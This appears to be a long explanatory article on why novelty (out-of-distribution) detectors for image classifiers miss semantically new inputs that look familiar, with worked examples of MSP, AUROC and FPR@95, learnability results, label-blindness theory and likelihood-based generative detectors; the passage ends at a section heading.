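# Why novelty detectors miss inputs that look familiar but mean something new

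## What novelty detectors do and how they are judged

A novelty detector runs alongside a machine-learning model and warns when an input is unlike the model's training data. Much of the literature calls this task out-of-distribution detection. Anomaly detection, outlier detection and open-set recognition are closely related, and the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) places them all in one framework.

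A warning is needed because a classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed list. For every photograph, a classifier trained on pictures of cats and dogs computes two raw class scores, called logits, and a function called softmax turns these into probabilities that add up to 1. If the photograph shows an aeroplane, the probabilities still add up to 1 and the classifier still picks the more probable animal, because the list has no entry for "neither". *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) gives real examples from a network with a thousand classes, including a picture of rocks that the network labelled "baseball".

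Classifiers often give their top class a high probability even when the input belongs to none of the classes they were trained on. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise into a classifier of handwritten digits, and the top digit received a probability of 91% on average. They wrote that such classifiers "fail silently". Part of the reason is geometric. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues, 2013) points out that a linear classifier draws a boundary between dogs and the other training classes, then labels everything on the dog side "dog", however far it lies from any training photograph. In the paper's illustration, a raccoon, which was absent from training, falls on the dog side.

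In medicine, a warning would send a difficult scan to a doctor. Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, also give the example of online tools that identify species from naturalists' photographs. A species missing from the tool's list should prompt a request for expert help, and finding such species is one of the aims. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with camera-guided aircraft landing, treats this kind of monitoring as a key way to check a running model. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, cite recent US and EU regulatory guidance on the subject.

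Some inputs that deserve a warning look normal. In *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems*, Tematelewo (2024) studied rain gauges blocked by dust or debris. A blocked gauge reports zero rainfall, which is also the most common correct reading in most places. Checking a single reading cannot distinguish a blocked gauge from a dry day, so all the methods in the study also use reports from neighbouring stations.

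### Familiar inputs, odd-looking ones and new ones

An in-distribution input comes from the same source as the training data and belongs to one of the training classes. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from some other source, or belongs to a class absent from training. Suppose that three photographs reach the cat–dog classifier: a blurred dog, an aeroplane and a fox. All three are OOD, though not for the same reason. (The aeroplane is an example from Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*.)

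The blurred dog is an example of covariate shift, in which the appearance changes but the correct label does not. The distribution of images, $p(x)$, differs between training and use, while $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label $y$ given the image $x$, stays the same. A sketch or cartoon of a dog would be another example.

The aeroplane and the fox are cases of semantic novelty, a change in what the input is or means, which most papers call "semantic shift". *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) defines semantic shift as the case where the set of training classes, $Y_{tr}$, and the set of test classes, $Y_{te}$, have no member in common, $Y_{tr} \cap Y_{te} = \emptyset$. People disagree about where a new meaning begins, but both available labels are wrong for these two photographs, and greater accuracy on cats and dogs would not help.

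The two kinds of change call for different responses. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) contrasts a system that encounters its first bicycle with one that starts to operate at night. The first system lacks a category for bicycles, while the second has all the categories it needs but may apply them less accurately, so its operators might want better lighting or more training images of the same things.

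Researchers also grade OOD inputs by how closely they resemble the training data. The aeroplane is far-OOD because its metal, straight edges and background of sky look nothing like a pet. The fox, with its fur, muzzle and pointed ears, is near-OOD. Studies draw the line between the two in different places, and Anthony and colleagues observe that "near-OOD" typically just means the difficult detection tasks. That usage is slightly circular because it relies on the assumption that resemblance is what makes detection hard.

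### A score and a threshold

Most detectors have a scoring function $s$ and a threshold $\tau$. The function gives each input $x$ a single number $s(x)$, which here is higher for more familiar inputs. The detector accepts $x$ as familiar if $s(x)$ is at least $\tau$ and flags it as OOD otherwise.

A designer can set the threshold using only familiar data, by choosing the value that accepts, say, 95% of a held-back batch. Choosing the score is harder, and there are three main approaches. With any of them, a single number doesn't show why an input scored low, so a warning about the blurred dog looks the same as a warning about the fox.

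Density detectors use a model to estimate how densely the training data fill each region of the input space. They score a new input by the estimated density at that point and treat inputs in sparse regions as novel.

Uncertainty detectors use the classifier's output, on the assumption that no class will score clearly higher than the others when the input is strange. Some use the logits of a single model. Others use an ensemble of models trained on the same task and treat disagreement among them as a sign of novelty.

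Feature-distance detectors measure how far a new input's features lie from those of the training data, and flag the input as novel if the distance is large. Features are the numbers a network computes in its inner layers, and these detectors usually take them from the last layer before the output.

The simplest score in common use belongs to the uncertainty family. It is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability that the classifier gives its top class. If $z_k$ is the logit for class $k$, then

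$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x)=\max_k\, p(y=k\mid x), \qquad p(y=k\mid x)=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

If a classifier gives a photograph a logit of 1 for cat and 3 for dog, softmax gives dog a probability of $e^3/(e^1+e^3)=20.1/22.8$, or 0.88, which is the MSP. Only the gap between the logits matters, so −9 and −7 would also give 0.88, even though two such low logits might be a sign that neither label fits. A gap of 4 gives 0.98, and a gap of zero gives 0.5, the lowest value possible with two classes. The fox will therefore get a low score if its two logits are close, and a high score if its fur and muzzle raise the dog logit well above the cat logit.

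### Marking a detector: AUROC and FPR@95

To compare detectors, researchers run them on a batch of familiar inputs and a batch of novel ones and see how well the scores separate the two. Suppose that a detector gives four familiar photographs the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and three novel ones 0.85, 0.6 and 0.3. (It cannot be MSP on two classes, which never drops below 0.5.)

Novelty detectors are usually judged by AUROC, the chance that a random familiar input gets a higher familiarity score than a random novel one. Suppose a detector scores four familiar and three novel inputs, which form twelve familiar-novel pairs. The familiar input at 0.9 scores higher than all three novel ones. Those at 0.8 and 0.7 each score higher than two, and the one at 0.4 scores higher only than the novel input at 0.3. The detector therefore orders 3 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 8 of the 12 pairs correctly, an AUROC of about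 67%. Random guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of familiar inputs accepted against the share of novel inputs accepted as the threshold falls from the top. By the time the detector accepts the novel inputs at 0.85, 0.6 and 0.3, it has accepted 25%, 75% and 100% of the familiar ones. Each novel input takes up a third of the plot's width, so the area is (0.25 + 0.75 + 1)/3, again 67%. The measure depends only on the order of the scores and requires no choice of threshold.

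A working detector needs a threshold, and FPR@95 describes what happens at one. It is the share of novel inputs accepted as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. With only four familiar photographs, the threshold must accept all four, since three would be only 75%. That puts it at 0.4, so the novel inputs at 0.85 and 0.6 are accepted, which is two out of three, or 67%. Lower is better, and guessing gives 95%. Without the one odd familiar photograph at 0.4, the threshold could be 0.7 and only one novel input would be accepted. The name, short for false positive rate, can mislead because "positive" here means familiar, so a false positive is a novel input that the detector missed.

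Neither measure accounts for how rare novel inputs are. Suppose a detector catches 90% of novel inputs and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. If one input in a thousand is novel, 100,000 inputs will produce 90 correct warnings and 4,995 false ones. Ahmed and Courville prefer average precision for this reason. It is calculated by ranking the inputs from most to least suspicious, finding the share of novel inputs down to each novel one, and averaging those shares. If the novel inputs in a batch of seven rank first, third and sixth, the shares are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, and the average precision is 72%. Guessing scores about the same as the share of novel inputs in the batch, which here is 43%.

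### Where the tests came from

Methods for spotting outliers in small tables of numbers are much older than deep learning. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) list density estimation, nearest neighbours and clustering among them, and say these methods become unreliable on data with as many dimensions as an image. The review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) traces the modern field to 2003 surveys of novelty detection and to Scheirer and colleagues' work on open-set recognition a decade later.

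What Scheirer and colleagues contributed was a formal statement of the problem. A recogniser must be able to answer "unknown", and returning the likeliest class is not enough. They measured how open a task is by

$$\text{openness}=1-\sqrt{\frac{2\times\text{training classes}}{\text{testing classes}+\text{target classes}}}.$$

The cat–dog classifier has two training classes, which are also its target classes. Testing it on cats, dogs, aeroplanes and foxes gives an openness of 18%, and testing it on a hundred classes gives 80%. The researchers also defined "open space risk" as the fraction of the space assigned to a label that lies far from any training example of that label. A good recogniser keeps this fraction small while still classifying the training classes correctly.

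Bendale and Boult extended the idea to deep networks. They found that a threshold on the softmax probability helped somewhat, but that only a small fraction of unknown inputs had low probabilities. *Learning and the Unknown*, a later survey, summarizes the objection as "uncertain is not unknown".

Hendrycks and Gimpel were more hopeful about softmax, and their paper set the pattern for later work. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits it with coining the phrase "out-of-distribution detection". They argued that softmax probabilities are poor measures of confidence but still useful for ranking inputs, because OOD inputs tend to score lower than correctly classified ones. The noise images averaged 91%, but MSP still reached an AUROC of 90% on them because real digits mostly scored even higher.

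They also needed novel inputs to test on. Earlier work had often relied on poor or proprietary data, so they used existing datasets and treated a whole second dataset as novel. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, the novel inputs came from SUN, a set of scenes, and MSP reached an AUROC of 95%. In one group of text experiments they instead held back subjects from the same collection, with AUROCs between 75% and 95%, but swapping whole datasets became common practice.

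After the swap, any difference between the two collections helps the detector, even if it is in cropping, resizing or compression rather than subject. Networks can easily pick up such differences. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) reports that a network trained to identify which of three large collections a photograph came from was right 92.7% of the time. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) links this ability to image resolution. Networks did best on the collection with the narrowest range of resolutions and worst on those whose ranges overlapped. These networks learned from examples of every collection, which a novelty detector normally cannot do, so the results show only that the cue is there.

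To test how well such a cue works alone, Ahmed and Courville built a detector that models only the values of single pixels in each colour channel, using a mixture of three bell curves, so it has no information about shape. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, its average precision was between 96.8% and 99.8% on four of five standard tests that take the novel images from another dataset. They then removed one CIFAR-10 class at a time from training and used it as the novelty, so that familiar and novel images came from the same source. Average precision fell to 11.17%, where guessing would score about 10%. They also noted that TinyImageNet, a popular "novel" set for CIFAR-10, contains dogs, cats, frogs and birds, which are all CIFAR-10 classes, so a detector was scored as correct for rejecting a cat that came from TinyImageNet.

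Real detectors lean the same way, to judge by an experiment that Liang and colleagues tucked into their own paper. Their method, ODIN, softens the softmax and nudges each image slightly before scoring it, and on the usual dataset swaps it beat MSP by a wide margin. They also split CIFAR-100, a set with a hundred classes, at random into 80 classes for training and 20 to serve as the novelty. The FPR@95 figures for one of their networks, trained on the 80 classes, were these:

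| Novel inputs | MSP | ODIN |
|---|---|---|
| Cropped TinyImageNet photographs | 72.9% | 22.7% |
| Resized scenes (LSUN) | 84.9% | 45.9% |
| Random uniform noise | 100.0% | 0.9% |
| The 20 held-out CIFAR classes | 84.1% | 81.1% |

ODIN removed most of the errors on noise and a large share of the errors on images from other sources, but almost none of the errors on new classes from the same source. Similar appearance may not fully explain this difference. CIFAR-100 has several kinds of tree, fish and vehicle, so a random split probably put closely related classes in both the training and held-out sets, making the held-out classes closer to the training classes in meaning as well as appearance.

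## Which differences count as differences in meaning

Suppose two classifiers receive the same photograph of a husky. One was trained to tell cats from dogs and correctly labels it "dog." The other was trained to name a hundred breeds, none of them the husky, so every label it can give is wrong. If semantic novelty means belonging to a class absent from training, the husky is novel to the breed classifier but not to the cat–dog classifier. Its novelty depends on the distinctions somebody chose when writing the labels.

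*Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers have never settled which distinctions should count as differences in meaning, and that benchmark designers use different criteria. As a result, some benchmarks are trivially easy, while others contain novelties that a detector has practically no chance of finding.

### Three hard cases

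A model that has learned the label "dog" will normally call a husky a dog, which is correct. This counts as a missed novelty only when a tester uses finer labels than the model learned.

A cat is clearly novel to a model that has learned only dogs, cars and trucks, because none of the model's labels fits. But the model can tell dogs from vehicles using only cues such as fur, legs and the absence of wheels, all of which cats share. Li and colleagues tested a similar case with the animals swapped, training a network on the aeroplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10 and then showing it dogs. Their detector, which measures how far an input's features lie from the centre of the nearest training class, had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. A plot of the features showed heavy overlap between dogs and cats. A new class can thus differ from a training class only in ways the network never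 had to learn to tell its training classes apart.

For an object classifier, a sketch of a dog is a covariate shift, because its label is still "dog". For a classifier that sorts pictures into photographs and paintings, the sketch belongs to a new class, and the dog is irrelevant. Long and colleagues point out that whether the background matters also depends on the task, since scenery is incidental to detecting objects but is what a scene classifier has to recognise.

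Kaur, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Using Semantic Information for Defining and Detecting OOD Inputs*, propose to settle such cases by the designer's intention. In their example, a classifier learns to tell sitting birds from flying ones, using training pictures that show sitting birds only on trees. They count a bird sitting on snow as familiar, because the designer would want the classifier to handle it. They count a tree with no bird as novel, even though trees are common in the training pictures. Pictures too dark or blurred to label also count as novel. They define an input as OOD if its relevant part has a low probability under an "intended distribution" that covers more than the training data.

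To estimate this distribution, Kaur and colleagues used a segmentation network, which assigns each pixel either to a class or to the background, and scored only the pixels assigned to a class. In a test on scenes of water or land without birds, their detector caught 99% of them, compared with 25% for MSP. The segmentation network had learned what a bird looks like from labelled data, so the improvement relied on further distinctions made by people. The definition is sensible, but someone still has to decide which part of a picture is relevant.

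### Where a difference can get lost

A novelty score comes at the end of a chain. The detector receives an input $x$, a network turns it into features $\phi(x)$, and a rule turns the features into a score $s$. Let $n$ be 1 if the input is novel and 0 if it is familiar. Then

$$I(n;x)\;\ge\;I(n;\phi(x))\;\ge\;I(n;s),$$

where $I(a;b)$, the mutual information, is the average number of bits by which knowing $b$ reduces uncertainty about $a$. Each step can lose information about novelty, and neither can add any. A miss can therefore arise in three places:

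- **In the input.** The same input could belong to a familiar class or to a new one, so the input does not settle the question.
- **In the representation.** The input contains the difference, but the network drops it when it computes the features.
- **In the score.** The features contain the difference, but the scoring rule ignores it or misreads it.

The blocked rain gauge is a case of loss in the input, because its reading of zero could equally come from a dry day. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied how such overlap between familiar and novel inputs affects detection in general. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, given more and more familiar examples, approaches the lowest error rate that any rule available to it could achieve. The algorithm must do this for every combination of familiar and novel data under consideration.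 They prove that no algorithm can do so if every possible combination is included.

The gauge illustrates the reason. If blockages are rare, the best rule accepts readings of zero, and if they are common, the best rule flags them. The training data come only from working gauges and contain no information about how common blockages will be, so the algorithm cannot know which rule to choose. Fang and colleagues express this as a condition that every learnable problem must satisfy:

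$$\inf_h R^{\alpha}(h)=(1-\alpha)\inf_h R^{\text{in}}(h)+\alpha\inf_h R^{\text{out}}(h).$$

Here $h$ is a rule and $\alpha$ is the share of inputs that are novel. $R^{\text{in}}$ and $R^{\text{out}}$ are the error rates on familiar and novel inputs, $R^{\alpha}$ is the error rate on the mixture, and "inf" is the lowest value any rule can reach. Accepting every reading makes $R^{\text{in}}$ zero, and flagging every reading makes $R^{\text{out}}$ zero, so the right-hand side is zero. The left-hand side is above zero because a single rule must treat all readings of zero alike, so it will be wrong about some of them.

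Detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and novel inputs do not overlap. Fang and colleagues prove this for families of rules with limited flexibility, under mild further conditions. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that detection can still be unlearnable when flexibility is unlimited. Any finite set of training examples leaves gaps where novel inputs might lie.

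A guarantee about the data can make detection learnable, for example that every novel input lies more than a known distance $\tau$ from all familiar ones. The algorithm can then accept anything within $\tau$ of a training example, since no novel input can be that close. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have some helpful property of this kind. But such a guarantee depends on how distance is measured, and choosing a measure means deciding which differences matter. When distance is measured in pixels, a photograph of a person smiling may be closer to one of the same person frowning than to one of a different person smiling.

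Researchers use a probe to tell loss in the representation from loss in the score. They freeze the trained network, collect its features for familiar and novel images, and train a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The probe's performance indicates what the features contain. A real detector will usually do worse because it has no labelled novel images to learn from. Long and colleagues applied a probe to a network trained on ImageNet-1K, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. On SSB-hard, a difficult set of new classes, the probe reached an AUROC of 96.8%, while the best of ten detectors reached 77.2%, so most of the shortfall was in the score. Li and colleagues also found some loss in the representation. Even with the largest network they tested, their probe fell more than five points short of a perfect AUROC on a hard set of new classes.

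A probe can rely on the same incidental cues as a detector tested on swapped datasets, so a high score does not prove that the features record a new meaning. A probe may also score low only because the difference is too complicated for a linear rule. This second problem was small on SSB-hard, where a more flexible probe raised the score only from 96.8% to 98.6%.

### The directions that labels pick out

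Long and colleagues give a mathematical account of how labels decide which differences a classifier responds to. Suppose that each input is a list of $d$ numbers and that each of the $k$ training classes forms a round cloud of points with centre $\mu_i$. They define the Semantic Difference Space as

$$\mathcal{S}=\text{span}\{\mu_1-\mu_2,\;\ldots,\;\mu_{k-1}-\mu_k\}.$$

The space $\mathcal{S}$ contains every direction you can make by scaling and adding the differences between class centres, so with $k$ classes it has at most $k-1$ dimensions. The Covariate Space contains every direction at right angles to $\mathcal{S}$. In this simple picture, $\mathcal{S}$ for a cat–dog classifier has one dimension, along the line from the average cat to the average dog.

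Their Theorem 1 concerns a linear classifier $f$, which computes each logit as a weighted sum of the input numbers, once training has converged. Take any two classes $a$ and $b$, including classes absent from training. If

$$\text{proj}_{\mathcal{S}}(\mu_a-\mu_b)=0,$$

so that their centres differ only in the Covariate Space, then $f$ produces the same distribution of outputs for both, however far apart they are.

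The proof follows the weights during training. Moving an input along a direction in the Covariate Space does not change which class is correct, so putting weight on that direction does not reduce the classification loss. Weight decay, a small penalty on large weights, then shrinks any weight on that direction. At each step, the square of the weight falls to at most $1-\eta\lambda$ times its previous value, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, so the weight tends to zero.

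They tested the theorem on four classes of points in four dimensions, each with a spread of 1 around its centre:

$$\mu_1=(2,2,2,2),\quad \mu_2=(2,-2,2,2),\quad \mu_3=(-2,2,2,2),\quad \mu_4=(-2,-2,2,2).$$

Subtracting gives $\mu_1-\mu_2=(0,4,0,0)$ and $\mu_1-\mu_3=(4,0,0,0)$. The last two coordinates cancel for every pair, so $\mathcal{S}$ is the plane of the first two coordinates. Before training, the researchers rotated all the data at random so that this plane did not line up with the classifier's input coordinates. They then compared points from class 1 with points from a new class.

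A new class centred at $(2,2,-2,-2)$ differs from class 1 only in the Covariate Space. The two centres are 5.7 apart and each cloud has a spread of 1, so a detector that measured distance in all four coordinates would separate them almost perfectly, but MSP had an AUROC of 50.5%. A new class centred at $(0,2,2,2)$ is only 2 away from class 1, but it lies halfway between class 1 and class 3, so the classifier gives those two labels similar probabilities, and MSP reached 78.4%. Reversing the last two coordinates as well raised this only to 79.5%.

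This kind of detection requires a difference inside $\mathcal{S}$, but such a difference is not always enough. For example, a new class centred at $(6,6,2,2)$ differs from class 1 inside $\mathcal{S}$ but lies even further from the other three classes than class 1 does. The classifier would therefore give label 1 an even higher probability, and MSP would rate the new class as more familiar than class 1 itself. In this case, the difference would be lost in computing the score.

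### The same pictures with different labels

The data points for photographs do not form round clouds, so Long and colleagues also trained deep networks on real images, changing only what the labels distinguished. One set of experiments used DomainNet, which shows the same kinds of object in six styles, including paintings, clip art and quick doodles (called Quickdraw). One network learned to name 300 kinds of object across five of the styles, and another learned to name the style of the same pictures. They then tested both networks on 50 new kinds of object in the known styles, and on known kinds of object in the sixth style.

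A second set used the dog photographs in ImageNet-1K, which by their count cover 126 breeds. One network learned 100 breeds as separate classes. For another, the researchers merged those 100 breeds into a single class, "dog", and added 99 classes of other things. The test was to detect the remaining 26 breeds. MSP's AUROC figures, averaged over three training runs, were these:

| What was new | Network taught that kind of distinction | Network taught another kind |
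|---|---|---|
| Objects | 75.1% (taught objects) | 51.4% (taught styles) |
| Dog breeds | 74.0% (taught breeds) | 51.4% (breeds merged) |
| Quickdraw style | 94.8% (taught styles) | 80.4% (taught objects) |
| Infographic style | 82.4% (taught styles) | 76.2% (taught objects) |
| Clip-art style | 84.5% (taught styles) | 53.0% (taught objects) |

The choice of detector made much less difference than the choice of labels. All 15 detection methods scored between 50% and 53% on new breeds when the labels merged breeds, and between 59% and 77% when the labels separated them. The pattern held when other randomly chosen breeds were held out.

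The style results bear on the sketch of a known object. A network trained to classify objects was not taught to treat a new style as a new class. It rarely flagged clip art as novel but flagged Quickdraw doodles fairly well, probably because it was much worse at recognising the doodles. It named 61.7% of the clip-art objects correctly and only 14.5% of the doodles. A doodle leaves out most of the colour, shading and detail that the network used to identify objects, so the change of style also altered the features that carried the meaning. Infographics fell between the two on both detection and recognition, with 21.9% of objects named correctly. Three styles are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that an object classifier is more likely to flag a new style when it fails to recognise the objects shown in that style.

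DomainNet also provided a clear case where the score lost information. On the network trained to classify styles, MSP detected Quickdraw at 94.8%, while a detector based on the distance to the nearest training features averaged 53.9% and varied widely between runs. MSP is calculated from the same features, so they must have contained the difference.

In the ImageNet experiment, the network trained only on dog breeds detected things that were not dogs at 95.2%, although it had never been taught what separates dogs from other objects. One might not expect this from the theory. Long and colleagues suggest that a picture of ice cream, for example, fits none of the classes because it contains nothing that resembles the marks of any breed. That would also explain why detectors generally do well on far-OOD tests, since a network need not have learned the exact distinction if the new input lacks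 all the features the network uses.

### Detectors that learn without labels

Some detectors are trained without labels, which are expensive. Their designers train a network on a substitute task made from the images themselves, then often score a new input by how far its features are from those of the training images. One task is to work out how far a picture has been rotated. Another, used in SimCLR, is to recognise that two differently cropped or recoloured copies come from the same picture.

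Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, prove a "label blindness" theorem about such detectors. It mirrors the result for classifiers, with the substitute task in the role of the labels. The theorem starts from an input with two independent parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$, so that knowing one gives no information about the other. The substitute task $y_1$ depends only on $x_1$. The features $z$ must be sufficient, which means that they contain everything the input contains about $y_1$. Finally, training must find the sufficient features that minimise

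$$\mathcal{L}=I(x;z)-\beta\, I(z;y_1).$$

This loss, called the information bottleneck, penalises all information the features store about the input and rewards information about the task, with $\beta$ setting the balance.

Under these premises, $I(x_2;z)=0$. All sufficient features contain the same amount of information about $y_1$, so their loss differs only by how much information they store in total. Storing information about $x_2$ therefore only increases the loss. If the labels that define novelty depend only on $x_2$, the features contain no information about them, and every score computed from the features must fail. Choosing the familiar images by those labels does not help, because it gives the network no information about $x_1$.

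Real features seldom meet these conditions exactly. For the approximate case, Yang and colleagues use Fano's inequality, which gives the lowest possible error rate for a given amount of information. If familiar and novel inputs are equally common and $e$ is the error rate in telling them apart, it becomes

$$-e\log_2 e-(1-e)\log_2(1-e)\;\ge\;1-I(n;z).$$

With no information in the features, $e$ is at least 50%. With a tenth of a bit it is at least 32%, and with half a bit it is at least 11%. A high error rate does not prove that the features contain little information, since the score may not use all of it.

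To test for label blindness, the researchers designed what they call Adjacent OOD detection. They take a single dataset, hold out a random quarter of its classes as the novelty and train on the rest, so that familiar and novel images overlap heavily in everything else. In a set of faces, for example, the same person may appear with both a familiar and a novel expression. They used seven facial expressions, 196 models of car and 101 kinds of food, and repeated each experiment three times. The AUROC figures for some of the detectors were these:

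| Detector | Faces | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained with labels, MSP | 70.8% | 69.2% | 78.8% |
| SimCLR, feature distance | 55.0% | 52.7% | 64.4% |
| Rotation task, feature distance | 46.6% | 50.7% | 50.7% |
| Diffusion model, reconstruction error | 54.7% | 53.8% | 52.9% |

The diffusion model is a generative model that fills in hidden parts of a picture, and the detector flags pictures that the model restores badly. Like the rotation task, filling in hidden parts doesn't require recognizing expressions. A network can determine which way up a face is without detecting whether the person is smiling, and the rotation detector did no better than chance on faces.

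Labels helped on all three datasets, but the labelled classifier still had an FPR@95 of 88% on faces. The unlabelled methods were weak on these datasets, but one of them, SimCLR, did reasonably well when the researchers held out classes from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They suggest this is probably because SimCLR learns the relevant features there and the classes look less alike.

Label blindness would predict these results, and Yang and colleagues take near-chance performance as a sign that the features contain little information about the labels. That is likely for the rotation task, but a low AUROC does not establish it, because Fano's inequality goes only from low information to high error, not the reverse. Showing whether the information was lost in the representation or in the distance score would require probing the features.

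### How well the premises fit real networks

Independence is the easiest premise to doubt. A smile changes the shape of the cheeks and eyes as well as the mouth, and a new model of car may have its own proportions and be more common in certain colours. A substitute task can pick up some of these cues by accident. Fano's inequality covers partial dependence, but using it requires a figure for the remaining information, which nobody knows for a class that has not yet appeared.

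Full compression is more contentious. Yang and colleagues treat it as generally true of deep networks, citing 2017 work by Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby. But ordinary training has no explicit term that penalises $I(x;z)$, so any compression has to arise indirectly. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by much of the same team, claims that a network trained on one kind of image drops the features that identify that kind. It concedes, however, that full compression may not occur in practice, possibly because networks are very large or weakly regularised.

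Long and colleagues' probe results also count against full compression. They probed the ImageNet-1K network on ImageNet-C, which contains corrupted versions of ordinary photographs, and on ImageNet-R, which shows known objects in forms such as drawings and sculptures. The correct labels are unchanged in both, yet the probe separated them from ordinary photographs with AUROCs of 98.7% and 96.4%. This should have been much harder if the network had kept only what its labels required. The labels may explain some of the result, since telling a thousand classes apart requires many distinctions, leaving little to discard, and corruption also damages the cues to an object's class. Even so, real networks keep a good deal that their labels do not obviously require. The near-chance results on merged breeds show only that 15 scores failed to find the new breeds, not that the features contained no trace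 of them.

The extension of Theorem 1 to nonlinear networks has a gap of its own. Under several conditions, including independent inputs, Long and colleagues prove an upper limit on how strongly the output can respond to a covariate feature $c_j$:

$$\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial c_j}\right|\;\le\;\frac{4\,\epsilon}{p_m\,P\,k_{\Delta}\,(b_j-a_j)^2}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a bound on the training loss, $b_j-a_j$ is the width of the range of $c_j$ under consideration, $p_m$ is the lowest probability density of $c_j$ in that range, $P$ is the probability of the region, and $k_{\Delta}$ is a constant that depends on the loss function. The limit falls to zero as the loss does, but the width appears squared in the denominator. If every training photograph was taken at almost the same brightness, the width is so small that the limit is too large to be useful. The theorem therefore applies to features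 that varied during training without affecting the label, but gives no useful limit for a feature that hardly varied, such as darkness for a network trained only on daylight pictures. The researchers describe the theorem as a conceptual extension of the linear case.

### A fault in the detector or in the question

Long and colleagues consider some tests unfair. A network trained on CIFAR-10 has one class for all dogs, so they think it is inappropriate to penalize it for failing to flag an unfamiliar breed as novel. They consider the same test acceptable for a network trained on ImageNet-1K, which has classes for many breeds. They want benchmark designers to first identify which distinctions the training labels teach, then choose novelties that differ in those respects.

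Yang and colleagues are concerned with safety and are less forgiving, because no one can choose which new inputs a system will meet in use. They prove that if the training data are a random sample, a finite training set always leaves some chance of meeting an input with an unseen label. Real training data are usually less representative than a random sample. A collection of medical images made today cannot include diseases that have yet to appear, and some of those may look much like known ones. Yang and colleagues accept that missing a new label is sometimes harmless. For example, if a system only has to report whether a patient has any disease, mistaking a new disease for a known one does no damage.

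A better test than the label list alone is whether the accepted label would lead to the right action. Calling a husky a dog is harmless in a photo album, but calling a new lung disease pneumonia may lead to the wrong treatment. That is a failure of the system, even if the training labels never distinguished the two diseases and no scoring rule applied to the model's features could have prevented it. Engineers who blame the detector would work on the score when they need different labels, different features or another measurement.

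Training a network with finer labels than its task requires should help it detect new classes, but this takes more labelling. When Long and colleagues merged the ImageNet-1K classes into their parent categories and retrained, both the probe's separation and the best detector's performance fell across their tests. No amount of labelling covers every case, however. Yang and colleagues cite a theorem by Federici and colleagues (2020) that whenever a representation discards information, some possible label can be predicted from the fuller version but not from the reduced one. Whoever trains the network has to guess which labels those will be and whether anyone will need them.

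## Novelty as low probability

Labels determine which differences a classifier learns, so one alternative is to ignore them and model the images themselves. A generative model trained on photographs of cats and dogs estimates how probable any image would be in that collection, and it should give a low probability to an aeroplane or a fox. Christopher Bishop proposed detecting novelty this way in 1994, using the model's learned probability density, $p_\theta(x)$, as the familiarity score.

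However, an improbable input is not necessarily novel. Li and colleagues imagine a collection with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each dog breed is about 100 times rarer than each cat breed. An accurate model would therefore tend to rate any dog as 100 times more suspicious than any cat, which doesn't help someone who wants to find other species.

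### How a generative model yields a likelihood

A density is an amount of probability per unit of volume, so you get the probability of a region by multiplying its density by its volume. A colour image of 32×32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The density a model gives to that point is called the image's likelihood.

A normalizing flow computes the likelihood exactly. It learns an invertible function $f$ that turns each image into a list of equally many numbers, and training pushes the lists for familiar images towards a standard Gaussian, a bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1 in every dimension. The likelihood is then

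$$\log p_\theta(x)=\log p_Z(f(x))+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|,$$

where $p_Z$ is the density of the Gaussian. The second term measures how much $f$ stretches the space around $x$. If $f$ has to spread a small region of images over a large region of the Gaussian, those images must have been densely packed. Glow and RealNVP are two well-known flows.

PixelCNN, another kind of model, predicts each colour value from the ones before it and multiplies the probabilities together. (Language models do the same with words, which gives the score known as perplexity.)

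An autoencoder compresses an image through a narrow layer and then reconstructs it. It doesn't give a likelihood, so detectors use the reconstruction error instead, on the assumption that the network reconstructs unfamiliar images badly. A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a probabilistic version that gives a lower bound on the likelihood. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images at many noise levels. It is mathematically equivalent to a flow that changes the image continuously, which gives a likelihood, but many detectors use the model's training loss or reconstruction error instead.

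Papers usually report image likelihoods in bits per dimension, which is $-\log_2 p_\theta(x)$ divided by the number of colour values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. The figure is roughly how many bits per value an ideal compression program based on the model would need to store the image.

### House numbers that look more familiar than the training data

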